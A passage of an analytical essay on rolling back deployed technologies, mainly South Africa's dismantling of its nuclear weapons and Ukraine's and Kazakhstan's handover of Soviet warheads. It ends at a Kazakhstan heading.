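# Technologies and capabilities rolled back after deployment

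## What counts as rolling back a technology?

A technological rollback, or reversal, means ending the use of a deployed technology and removing some or all of the stocks, production capacity and knowledge behind it. Rollbacks have happened even though reversal looks close to impossible once factories exist, customers depend on the product or rival states hold the same weapon. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Ukraine and Kazakhstan inherited thousands of Soviet warheads in 1991 and had sent the last of them to Russia by mid-1996. Governments destroyed the chemical weapons they had declared. Manufacturers stopped making nearly all CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-damaging gases that once cooled most refrigerators), and refineries stopped adding lead to petrol for cars. The insecticide DDT and the mineral fibre asbestos have been only partly rolled back, because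 many countries have banned them but others still use them.

### Four layers

A country that "gave up" a technology may only have stopped using it, or it may also have given up its existing stocks, production capacity or knowledge. In general, each of these is harder to restore than the one before.

Ending use is the easiest part of rolling back a technology, and the easiest to reverse. The 1991 START treaty let the United States and Russia turn nuclear bombers into conventional ones, provided they based the converted aircraft separately and altered them so they could no longer carry nuclear arms. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the London charity VERTIC, warn that a state could quickly undo some conversions of this kind.

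Stocks are the items already made, such as warheads in a vault, shells in a depot or gas in a cylinder. The US Department of Energy counts a warhead as dismantled once workers have separated its high explosive from its fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the nuclear explosion. The pit, the shaped core of that material, may then be stored intact, ready for use in another weapon.

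Production capacity includes the plants that enrich uranium, the workshops that machine it and the lines that fill shells. Some treaties restrict both stockpiles and production. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy their stockpiles and forbids them to make new weapons (Chemistry World, *World's declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job*).

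When a technology is rolled back, knowledge of it lasts longest. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, think a government may find it easy to close its weapons institutes but that eliminating the knowledge behind them is virtually impossible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, is a little more hopeful. He treats a weapons complex as a network of people, plants, money and institutions that somebody has to keep funding, staffing and repairing. If that effort lapses, the network starts to deteriorate, and so does its tacit knowledge (skill that people gain by practice and that documents never fully capture).

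Ritchie also separates a state's capacity to reverse disarmament from its intent to do so. The four layers describe only capacity. A country could lose every plant and still want its weapon back, or keep its plants and have no interest in rearming, so a rollback's depth is different from its stability, even if the two often go together.

### Restraint, obsolescence and cleaning up

Rollback is easy to confuse with restraint, which means holding a technology back before anyone deploys it. Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, defines restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. One of his examples is Edward Teller's idea for a ten-gigaton nuclear bomb, which was never built. Restraint at that stage leaves nothing to collect, dismantle or inspect.

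A technology is obsolete when hardly anybody wants it any more. An essay on extinct objects in Places Journal pictures a flying boat from the late 1930s, a type of aircraft that airlines dropped because better ones came along. In a rollback, somebody still wants the technology, and a government has to stop them, pay them or persuade them to give it up. The distinction can be blurry. According to Maas, electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then lost it because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine, which is closer to fashion than to policy. Research on technological decline does not always make the distinction either. The work that Ritchie surveys groups outright bans, planned phase-outs, substitution and slow decline together as discontinuation, and he adds that hardly anyone has studied the deliberate dismantling of a large technical system.

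Cleanup is also separate from rollback. A country that stops using leaded petrol still has lead in its roadside soil, and CFCs stay in the air for decades after the last factory closes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the convention's inspection body, confirmed that the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition on 7 July 2023 at Blue Grass in Kentucky (OPCW, 2023). That completed the rollback of declared stocks, but inspectors still had to monitor the closing of the last two destruction plants and the disposal of their waste, as OPCW (2023) noted soon afterwards. Asbestos is hard to classify under any scheme, because the material inside an old wall is both a stock in use and a hazard still to be removed.

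Most of the relevant literature is about restraint, and worry about AI prompted much of it. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment after development. A few of the cases in his 2022 essay are rollbacks in the sense used here, such as the Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms and the end of the Vietnam-era weather-control programmes, but most are technologies that nobody fielded. The research group AI Impacts studies "resisted technological temptations", which its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as cases where an actor could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held off because of harms to others. The group's three finished studies concern geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists CFCs and chemical weapons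 among plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

Lessons from cases of restraint apply only partly to rollback. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that blocking deployment also slows development, because producers learn to make things cheaply by making a lot of them. Opposition to nuclear power after about 1970 had this effect, since building fewer plants meant less learning, and the resulting high costs discouraged further construction. By the time a rollback begins, producers have already done this learning. The same essay acknowledges that it is hard to say who would have profited in its three cases, which weakens them as evidence that people resisted a temptation. A rollback has less of this problem, because existing owners and customers can say what they stand to lose.

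### The inspectors' test

On 24 March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and later abandoned them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material worldwide, sent a team to assess what remained. Officials showed the team weapon components, some only partly destroyed. The team recommended completely destroying any part, photograph or drawing that could reveal the design, so it had to define what counted as destroyed.

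The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) gives three alternative meanings. Either nobody could any longer measure or reproduce the item's critical dimensions, or recognise its intended function, or restore it faster or more cheaply than they could redesign or rebuild it. The third meaning applies well beyond bomb parts, and the agency used nearly the same rule for two shafts that South Africa had sunk in the Kalahari desert for underground tests. It agreed to regard the shafts as useless once restoring them would be harder or more expensive than building new ones. In July 1993 the South Africans filled them with sand and cast reinforced concrete plugs at several levels while inspectors watched.

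The rule compares the time and money needed to restore a damaged item with the time and money needed to make a new one. Once restoration would take at least as much of both, damaging the item further causes no more delay, because a government that wanted the weapon back would build a new one. Further delay then depends on how hard it is to build new weapons with the plants, material and people the country has left. A state that destroys every warhead but keeps its whole production line meets the rule for each warhead, yet has barely delayed its own rearmament.

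South Africa's nuclear weapons programme shows how heavily a rollback can depend on one layer of a technology, in this case the supply of enriched uranium. By the middle of 1977 its engineers had made a gun-type device, which fires one piece of uranium into another, complete except for its core of highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of the isotope uranium-235). The pilot enrichment plant did not produce enough material for a core until the second half of 1979. Closing that plant in February 1990 therefore probably set back any future programme more than shredding the drawings did. But the uranium from the dismantled weapons went back to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. A later government that wanted to rebuild the weapons would have found the slowest step already done, although the uranium was under IAEA safeguards, meaning regular accounting and inspection.

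Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, regards strict irreversibility as a fiction. His *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament*, published by New Paradigms Forum, argues that anyone who has built nuclear weapons from scratch can do so again, and far more easily, since everyone now knows that it is possible. He is surely right that rearmament can't be made impossible. But a country that knows a bomb works still has to enrich the uranium, and the two-year wait in South Africa had nothing to do with doubts about whether a bomb could be built. Ford accepts that it is interesting to ask how difficult, slow and expensive rearmament would be, and the other authors more or less start from those questions.

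Cliff and colleagues rank disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to reverse, rather than using the dictionary meaning of "irreversible". At the low end, a state takes its warheads apart and keeps everything else. At the high end, it has no weapons-usable material, no plants to make any and no workshops to shape it. North Korea's disablement of its Yongbyon nuclear site belongs near the low end, since the measures there would have delayed a restart by about a year. The order of the steps also matters. A state that changed its mind a year after scrapping its last warhead could not rearm quickly if it had closed its enrichment plants years earlier, but most of those plants would still be standing if it had planned to close them after the warheads were gone.

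Later work has added measures to the scale. Mayhew and colleagues report that an international partnership on disarmament verification proposed four in 2018: the cost of rebuilding, its difficulty, the time it would take and the likelihood that others would notice. The last differs from the others because being noticed does not itself make rebuilding harder. Cliff and colleagues argue that inspection can detect rearmament and perhaps deter it, but cannot prevent it, so a closely monitored rollback may still be easy to reverse.

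No one has managed to define the point at which a rollback becomes irreversible. IAEA rules have long let inspectors stop tracking nuclear material that is "practically irrecoverable", but Mayhew and colleagues recount that a 1989 consultants' meeting tried and failed to turn the phrase into technical criteria, partly because nuclear waste varies so much from one fuel to another. Not everyone wants rollbacks to be irreversible, either. The writer Jonathan Schell argued that disarmed states should keep the means to rebuild their weapons, because each would hesitate to cheat if it knew the others could soon follow. The US National Academy of Sciences replied that permitted weapons work would give cheats cover, and that in a crisis states might race each other to rearm. The Academy's objection seems stronger, at least where rivals distrust each other, but Schell's argument means that an easily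 reversed rollback can be a deliberate choice rather than a failure.

### The cases side by side

The dates below for Ukraine and Kazakhstan follow the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. Ukraine had warheads to give up, but the same source notes that it never gained operational control of them, meaning the practical ability to arm, target and launch them.

| Case | Deployment | Reversal | Layers reached |
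|---|---|---|---|
| South African warheads | First device 1979; first deliverable prototype 1982 | Production stopped 1989; uranium out of the weapons by September 1991; most documents gone by March 1993 | Use, stocks and production; knowledge on paper only |
| Ukrainian warheads | Soviet deployment in the Cold War; inherited 1991 | Last strategic warhead left June 1996 | Stocks, including missiles and silos |
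| Kazakh warheads | Soviet deployment in the Cold War; inherited 1991 | Last strategic warhead left April 1995 | Stocks |
| Chemical weapons | First World War | Convention in force 1997; last declared munition destroyed July 2023 | Use, declared stocks and production |
| CFCs | About 1930 | Treaty 1987; general end of production 1996 in richer countries, 2010 in poorer ones | Production and most new use; old equipment only in part |
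| Leaded petrol | 1923 | National phase-outs from the 1970s; last sales for cars 2021 | Use in road vehicles and most production; some aircraft still burn leaded fuel |
| DDT | 1940s | National bans from the 1970s; global treaty in force 2004 | Farm use; spraying against malaria continues |
| Asbestos | Late nineteenth century | National bans from the 1980s | Use and production in some countries only |

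Few of the dates in the reversal column are reliable on their own, because a reversal can take years. South Africa took more than three years to get from stopping production to burning its papers, and the chemical weapons states took 26 years from the convention's entry into force to destroy their declared stockpiles. The chemical row covers only those declared stockpiles. OPCW has verified the destruction of over 72,000 tonnes, but The Journal reports a belief that some states keep secret reserves. The table includes only cases where a reversal at least partly happened, so it cannot show how often attempts fail.

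Knowledge is the emptiest layer. Only South Africa set out to destroy any, and what it destroyed was paper.

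## Why did South Africa dismantle its nuclear weapons?

South Africa built its bombs over about fifteen years and dismantled them in about eighteen months. Much of what historians know about both comes from people who took part. Stumpf (1995), a lecture to a disarmament conference, gives an unusually detailed account of the dismantling. Waldo Stumpf ran the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), which had made the uranium for the bombs, and chaired the committee in charge of dismantling them. He knew the details, but he also had his own and his government's reputations to protect.

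### From mining explosives to bombs

The programme began as a mining project. South Africa has a lot of uranium, and in 1969 its atomic energy board set up a committee to study whether nuclear explosions could be useful in mining. The minister of mines approved secret research in March 1971. That year, engineers started building the pilot enrichment plant, the Y Plant, which used a locally developed method of spinning uranium gas through stationary tubes.

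The plant produced highly enriched uranium (HEU) slowly. All its stages first ran together in March 1977, and operators withdrew the first small batch of HEU only in January 1978. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it. The reaction shut the plant for eight months, and the plant produced no more HEU until July 1981. Armscor, the state arms company that took over the bomb work in 1979, finished less than one device a year because it had to wait for uranium.

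The sources disagree about when the project became a weapons programme. According to the IAEA, the prime minister redirected it towards a limited nuclear deterrent in 1974. Stumpf maintains that the 1974 approval covered peaceful explosives and a test site, and that the official aim changed only in about 1977. The date affects who gets the blame, because Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975 and the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor in 1976. Stumpf thinks American fuel cut-offs probably pushed his country to build the bomb, which is hard to believe if the prime minister had already chosen to do so in 1974. But the same device and test shaft would have served either purpose, so the official aim may not have meant much at the time.

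In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted the test site in the Kalahari. American diplomats confronted South Africa with photographs, and it abandoned the site before a planned test with a dummy core but continued its weapons work. South Africa was already under sanctions for apartheid, its system of white minority rule, and officials expected more whatever they did about the bomb. André Buys, who later led Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy, summed up the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a book chapter named after his remark, examines why outside pressure failed for so long.

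In April 1978 the government adopted a three-phase strategy. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would privately tell certain powers, such as the United States, hoping they would step in. If they did nothing, it would consider announcing the bomb or setting one off underground. The bomb was meant more to frighten Washington into helping than to destroy anything. Stumpf is firm that nobody planned to use it in battle, and the strategy never got past its first phase.

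P. W. Botha, who led the country from 1978 to 1989, approved a plan for seven weapons in 1979. Engineers had finished two devices by the end of 1982. In September 1985 Botha's government reviewed the programme, confirmed the limit of seven gun-type devices and stopped work on plutonium bombs. The record after 1985 gives little support to Stumpf's view that this review was possibly the first sign of the eventual reversal. Four of the six completed devices date from 1987 to 1989, and the weapons budget rose from about 10 million rand a year in the early 1980s to between 20 and 25 million by the end of the decade. Armscor also built new laboratories for more advanced designs. When the programme ended, those laboratories were nearly finished and Armscor had made the uranium core for a seventh device.

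### How the dismantling was done

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. As Stumpf remembers it, de Klerk soon told a few ministers and officials that he would make the country respectable again by turning it into a full democracy and scrapping the bombs so that it could join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In November, de Klerk approved a dismantling plan in principle and ended weapons production.

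The AEC shut the Y Plant on 1 February 1990. The next day de Klerk announced that he would release Nelson Mandela and lift the ban on Mandela's party, the African National Congress (ANC). On 26 February he confirmed the nuclear decision in writing, ordering Armscor to take apart the six devices and the unfinished seventh, melt down the uranium and return it to the AEC.

Stumpf's committee of officials from the AEC, Armscor and the defence force spent the next few months writing safety and security procedures. De Klerk appointed a retired academic to audit the process. Work on the first weapon started in July 1990. Technicians sorted the parts by how much they would reveal about the design. They cut up and melted the sensitive metal parts, detonated the explosive ones, and broke others down into raw material or harmless pieces. The machine tools that had shaped the uranium went to commercial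 users after decontamination.

Armscor sent the uranium back in stages from 14 March 1991, and the last of it arrived during the night of 5 to 6 September. South Africa had already joined the NPT on 10 July. Stumpf opens his lecture by saying the deterrent was fully dismantled before then, but by his own chronology the last weapons uranium came back eight weeks later. The IAEA's checks started from a separate safeguards agreement, which South Africa signed on 16 September, ten days after the final delivery.

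Only a small circle knew any of this. In November 1989 a foreign ministry official recorded the AEC's advice that South Africa should admit to inspectors that it had enriched uranium to weapons grade, but never that it had made weapons. The AEC expected inspectors to find traces of HEU in the Y Plant even after three years of cleaning. De Klerk accepted the plan. The country's first declaration to the IAEA listed several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium without mentioning bombs. Stumpf recalled that the inspectors never asked about weapons, so South Africa never had to lie.

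Stumpf defends the silence by arguing that the NPT does not require a new member to describe its past, and that South Africa feared being treated like Iraq, whose secret weapons programme inspectors were then uncovering. The first argument is a fair reading of the treaty, but the second can explain only why South Africa kept quiet in 1991, because officials had proposed the cover story in November 1989, nine months before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

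After South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the ANC suspected that it was hiding bomb components, and the ANC demanded a full account. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents. Officials finished destroying them on 23 March, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs the next day.

### Rival explanations

De Klerk and Stumpf both say South Africa dismantled its weapons because the threat had gone, and the timing fits. In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed accords that sent the Cuban troops home and gave Namibia, until then under South African rule, its independence. Soviet support for the region's liberation movements was also fading. But Armscor went on building weapons for most of 1989, so the accords alone did not end the programme. The fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 came too late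 to have given de Klerk the idea, if Stumpf is right about what de Klerk told his ministers in September. De Klerk himself gave it a smaller role, telling the historian Robin Möser that the changed situation had left potential opponents without their arguments for keeping the bombs.

Some officials had stopped believing the bomb was useful while the threat still existed. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, describe an unsigned foreign ministry memorandum of September 1988, three months before the accords. Its author asked against whom a nuclear weapon could usefully be dropped in such a sparsely populated region, and pointed out that ANC attacks and sanctions had continued. The author also warned that revealing the bomb, the last step in the 1978 strategy, might provoke the superpowers into striking first. The memorandum is better evidence than the memoirs because it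 was written before anyone had decided to disarm, so its author had no decision to justify. It also shows that Armscor and the AEC still wanted to keep the weapons in 1988.

**South Africa wanted to end its isolation.** Sanctions were hurting by the late 1980s. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* puts economic growth between 1975 and 1991 at about 1.6 per cent a year, while the population grew by about 3 per cent. But sanctions were also hurting in 1985, when Botha's government chose to keep its bombs. The chapter's explanation is that giving them up would have brought little relief while apartheid lasted. The main American sanctions law, passed in 1986, set five conditions for lifting its sanctions, all concerning political reform. Because apartheid was still in place in December 1989, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could offer South Africa little in return for joining the NPT.

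To end South Africa's isolation, de Klerk had to give way on both apartheid and nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush lifted sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the NPT, but the treaty mattered less to their removal than the timing suggests, because de Klerk had already met the five political conditions by June. Joining did matter for nuclear trade and for the country's place in the IAEA, and it would have been very hard to do with inspectors on the way and six bombs still in storage. South Africa no longer needed the weapons once the threat had ended, but it had to destroy them because it wanted to end its isolation.

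Cost is the weakest explanation for the dismantlement. Stumpf puts the programme's total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, about 200 million dollars at the 1995 exchange rate, and offers the figure as proof that a modest arsenal is cheap. The foreign ministry did complain of vast costs in its memorandum, and peace in Angola put pressure on the whole defence budget. Van Wyk and Möser report that by 1989 Armscor was no longer committed to the bomb and saw a better future in satellites and conventional delivery systems. Cost may have weakened the programme's defenders, but the sums were small and the government had raised spending throughout the 1980s.

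**White leaders did not want the ANC to have the bomb.** *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* calls the end of apartheid the immediate cause of disarmament and attributes the decision largely to racist fear of a black government with nuclear weapons. There is good evidence that people close to de Klerk thought this way. The record of the AEC's views from November 1989, the month de Klerk approved the plan, shows that it wanted to join the NPT quickly because the ANC might take power. Niel Barnard, then head of the intelligence service, later called the prospect of an ANC bomb an important reason for dismantling, and said he had worried about Mandela's closeness to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi.

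There is less evidence that the ANC motivated de Klerk himself. Van Wyk and Möser note that he never gave it as a reason. Stumpf also denies that de Klerk feared the ANC would use the bombs irresponsibly. But he says that handing power from a white minority to a black majority was already complicated, and asks how anyone would have handed over bombs as well. That is still a reason to destroy them before the ANC took power. De Klerk's government kept the HEU, which is slight evidence against this motive, because a government determined to deny its successor any route to a bomb would presumably have got rid of it.

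De Klerk also says that he had moral misgivings about the weapons since he first learned of them as a minister. Van Wyk and Möser list him as a member of the cabinet committee that oversaw the programme from 1978, so any doubts he had did not stop it. Purkitt and Burgess (2002), in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, think that political psychology deserves more attention in this case. The change of president supports their view, since Botha and de Klerk led the same party and faced the same sanctions, but only de Klerk was willing to give up the bomb.

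In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) tested three explanations against dozens of interviews with the people involved: security, the interests of the nuclear establishment, and outside economic pressure. He found partial support for each and concluded that their predictions overlap too much for one case to decide between them. That seems right for 1989, when the security threat, international isolation and white rule were all ending. The end of the Angolan war probably made the bombs unnecessary, and the plan to end the country's isolation made them a liability. The approach of majority rule made it urgent to get rid of them, at least for Barnard and the AEC.

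### Few people to persuade

De Klerk's decision was easy to carry out, whatever his motives. He could order the weapons destroyed without negotiating with anyone, because South Africa had enriched the uranium, built the weapons and stored them in its own vaults. No ally relied on them for protection, and no foreign government had a say in their fate.

There was little opposition at home either, because voters and most politicians did not know the bombs existed. Robin Möser's *Disarming Apartheid* (2024) describes how a small number of people in government decided whether to join the NPT, and knowledge of the bombs was just as restricted. Secrecy helped de Klerk, whose right-wing opponents were watching him for signs of a sell-out. According to van Wyk and Möser, this scrutiny was one reason he delayed signing the NPT, a public act, while the secret dismantling went ahead.

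The few people who knew about the programme had little reason to resist ending it. The armed forces had no battle plans that depended on the bomb, and Liberman describes militaries as ambivalent about going nuclear. De Klerk recalled that nobody argued forcefully against him at the meeting in September 1989. Stumpf also remembers no debate about the decision, only about how to carry it out. Both men had reasons to remember it that way. Still, although Armscor and the AEC had defended the programme only a year earlier, neither seems to have resisted once the new president had decided.

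Because the government denied having bombs, it could not ask for anything in return for scrapping them, although it could still have asked for a reward for joining the NPT. Barnard recalled that he and others drew up a wish list of what Western governments should grant in exchange for South Africa's signature, but nobody sent it to Washington or London.

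## Why did Ukraine and Kazakhstan give up the warheads on their soil?

Unlike de Klerk, the leaders of Ukraine and Kazakhstan could not disarm simply by giving an order. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 30,000 nuclear warheads in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Only Russia could launch them, but the other three could refuse to hand over the warheads on their land, and Ukraine held out for two years.

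Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, with more than 4,500 weapons according to *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a published debate about Mariana Budjeryn's history *Inheriting the Bomb*. The strategic weapons were long-range and aimed at the United States. The rest were tactical weapons, meant for the battlefield, and Russia had removed all of those from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus by May 1992.

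| Country | Strategic warheads in 1991 | Tactical weapons in 1991 | Last strategic warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | about 1,900 | 2,883 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | about 1,410 | no firm count | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 81 | no firm count | November 1996 |

Counts of Ukraine's strategic weapons differ on how many the bombers had. *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (Mearsheimer 1993) and *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn 2017) both count 176 long-range missiles carrying 1,240 warheads. For the bombers, Mearsheimer adds 416 bombs, giving a total of 1,656 weapons, while Sinovets and Budjeryn count 1,068 nuclear cruise missiles.

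### Who could launch them?

The former Soviet republics agreed in December 1991 to keep the strategic weapons under one command. The presidents of the four nuclear republics were to decide jointly on any launch, over a special telephone line, but launch authority rested with Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the joint forces. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, told the French foreign minister in January 1992 that Yeltsin had signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency.

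Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a "blocking button" to stop a launch from his territory. In April 1992 an expert told him that nobody could build one into the system without Russia's consent. Kravchuk settled for a spoken code, which he shared with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, the commander of the missile army in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was not supposed to carry out a launch order from Moscow unless Kravchuk gave him the code. This veto depended on Mikhtyuk's loyalty, and no crisis ever tested it.

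Ukrainian troops had physical custody of the warheads, although their president could not fire them. Budjeryn's book said that Moscow still ran the three central warhead stores. But Steven Pifer, who had negotiated with Ukraine as an American diplomat, remembered Ukrainian officials telling him otherwise in 1993, and retired Russian officers later told him the same. Budjeryn conceded the point after reading a former missile commander's memoir.

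Having the warheads on its soil gave Ukraine something to bargain with. In February 1992 Kravchuk halted the removal of tactical weapons, complaining that Ukraine could not check whether Russia was destroying them. The transfers resumed in late April, after Yeltsin agreed to let Ukrainian representatives help verify the destruction. Kravchuk's government then insisted on a say in what happened to the strategic warheads.

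### Could Ukraine have taken control?

Ukraine had a better start than most countries that have built a bomb. Its Pivdenmash factory had made the 46 SS-24 missiles on its territory, and two firms in Kharkiv made missile guidance systems and the hardware that blocked unauthorised launches. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates from 1993 that Ukraine could have gained launch control in 6 to 18 months, and quote Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, who thought the initial cost would be relatively small.

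The missiles were poorly suited to Ukraine's needs. The SS-24s had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, too long for targets in European Russia. The 130 older SS-19s had flown about 1,000 kilometres in tests, roughly the distance to Moscow, but they came from a Russian factory, burned toxic, corrosive fuel, and were due to reach the end of their service life in 1998. In *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022), Budjeryn says Ukraine could not have deterred Russia with the missiles because their ranges were 10,000 kilometres or more. The SS-19 tests in her own earlier paper suggest that this claim is too broad. Her argument also leaves out the bombers' cruise missiles, which Blair considered the easiest strategic weapons to seize.

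Maintaining an arsenal would have been much harder for Ukraine than seizing one. Ukraine's foreign ministry expected the warheads to expire within five to ten years. The country mined uranium but had no plants to enrich it, separate plutonium or make warheads. In mid-1993 its space agency studied what it would take to build an enrichment plant, a warhead factory and a new control system for the SS-24s. In an interview 24 years later, the only source for the figure, the agency's former head recalled an estimate of 3 billion dollars. That is about fifteen times what Stumpf says South Africa spent on its whole programme. The foreign ministry estimated that reprocessing material from old warheads would cost a further 400 to 500 million dollars a year. Sinovets and Budjeryn conclude that Ukraine could have done all this with time and money, and that North Korea and Pakistan succeeded from worse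 starting points.

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons. He argued that only they could deter Russia from trying to reconquer it, because Russia was about three times as powerful and would always win a conventional war, and no Western country would promise to fight for Ukraine. To show that they would survive a surprise attack, he supposed that Russia destroyed every Ukrainian bomber and 90 per cent of the missiles. Ukraine would still have 18 missiles with 128 warheads, and if only a tenth of those warheads got through, 13 would hit Russian cities.

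Mearsheimer's calculation assumes that Ukraine could already launch the missiles. In the months before it gained control of them, it could have fired none, and Russia would have had a strong reason to attack. He replied that Russia could never be certain that Ukraine would not retaliate with a nuclear warhead. But Russian officers ran the launch system and knew better than anyone what Ukraine could do with it.

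Steven Miller of Harvard answered Mearsheimer in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* with "The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent." Miller granted that the arguments for the weapons, that they would keep peace in the region and protect Ukraine, were not trivial. Mearsheimer had himself listed the main objections: other countries might copy Ukraine, Ukraine might not manage the weapons safely, Russia might attack to stop it, and deterrence might fail. He accepted that a nuclear Ukraine could cripple the NPT but thought preventing a war mattered more. He also said Ukraine would inevitably keep the weapons, a prediction that proved wrong within a year.

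Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, received both articles in translation. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, members asked the next day for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's article and none of Miller's. Yet Sinovets and Budjeryn found only one prominent figure who argued in terms of deterrence, a former missile commander named Volodymyr Tolubko. He wanted a joint force with Russia to deter the United States. Yuriy Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in the Rada, wanted to keep the SS-24s until they wore out, to gain time for a better security arrangement.

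Some of this evidence comes from interviews in 2017, when Kravchuk and Kostenko both said that Ukraine had never seriously considered taking control. Neither had much to gain by saying so, since by then many Ukrainians wished it had. However, Sinovets has since written, citing her own 2016 interview with Kravchuk, that he was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent.

### What Ukraine wanted instead

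In July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, the Rada declared that the country intended to become neutral and free of nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear and against the officials in Moscow who had covered it up. The declaration's drafters also reasoned that Ukraine could not be independent while Moscow commanded a missile army on its territory, so giving up the weapons was a way to get the Soviet military out.

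Ukraine's enthusiasm for disarmament cooled as relations with Russia worsened. Blair (1993), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, traces the change to the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, when the plotters sent a general to Kyiv to demand that Ukraine obey them. Russia then claimed the Black Sea Fleet, based in Crimea, and Russian politicians began to question whether Crimea belonged to Ukraine. In April 1992 the Rada first made security guarantees a condition of disarmament. By the end of the year Ukraine's foreign ministry was saying that Ukraine had as much right as Russia to the Soviet arsenal. Kravchuk wanted that right recognised so he could ask for guarantees and payment in return for giving it up.

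Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had practical reasons to give up the weapons. Ukraine relied on Russia to service the warheads and the SS-19 missiles, and Kravchuk told a Canadian journalist that his country could become "a hostage of its own missiles". Russia also supplied the fuel for the nuclear power stations that provided about 30 per cent of Ukraine's energy. Ukraine's economy was shrinking, and if it had kept the warheads it would probably have lost the aid and diplomatic partnership that Western governments were offering.

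### Three agreements

The Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 made Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus parties to the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet strategic arms. In return, the three promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". The protocol did not settle who owned the warheads, and its treatment of Ukraine as a Soviet successor gave the Rada an argument for claiming them. In April 1993, according to UNITED24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace*, 162 politicians signed a list of 13 conditions for ratifying START. The Rada ratified the treaty that November, but refused to be bound by the promise to join the NPT and offered to give up only 36 per cent of the missiles and 42 per cent of the warheads. The United States and Russia rejected the vote. Pifer wondered whether Kravchuk's government and the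 Rada were playing good cop and bad cop, but when he asked a former Ukrainian official in 2019, the official avoided the question.

Kravchuk and Yeltsin failed to reach a deal at a summit in September 1993, so American diplomats joined the talks directly. The presidents of the three countries signed the Trilateral Statement on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send every strategic warhead to Russia, Russia would pay for the uranium in them with reactor fuel, and the United States would fund the destruction of the missiles, silos and bombers. Budjeryn thinks the compensation mattered to Ukraine partly because it amounted to an admission that the warheads were Ukraine's to give up. The Rada dropped its conditions and voted in November 1994 to join the NPT.

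The security part of the deal followed on 5 December 1994, when Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and not to use economic pressure to make it serve their interests. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it, and to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone threatened it with them. All four signatories agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Kazakhstan and Belarus received nearly identical documents the same day, and France and China later gave Ukraine similar assurances separately (Euromaidan Press, 2014).

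Ukraine had asked for security guarantees but received assurances. A guarantee commits a country to defend another, by force if necessary, as NATO members do under Article 5. An assurance is mainly a promise about the giver's own behaviour. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* recounts that the American secretary of state, James Baker, told a Senate hearing that his government did not think formal guarantees appropriate. The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994) lists the English, Russian and Ukrainian texts as equally authentic, but the distinction is clear only in the English one, because the other two use the ordinary word for guarantees.

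Ukraine's negotiators knew that the memorandum's commitments were limited. Budjeryn describes most of the clauses as copied from the UN Charter, the 1975 Helsinki Final Act and promises the nuclear powers had already made to other NPT members. Only the duty to consult was new. The promise to go to the Security Council offered little protection against Russia, Ukraine's main concern, because Russia can veto the council's resolutions. The memorandum also set no penalties for violations.

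### Kazakhstan

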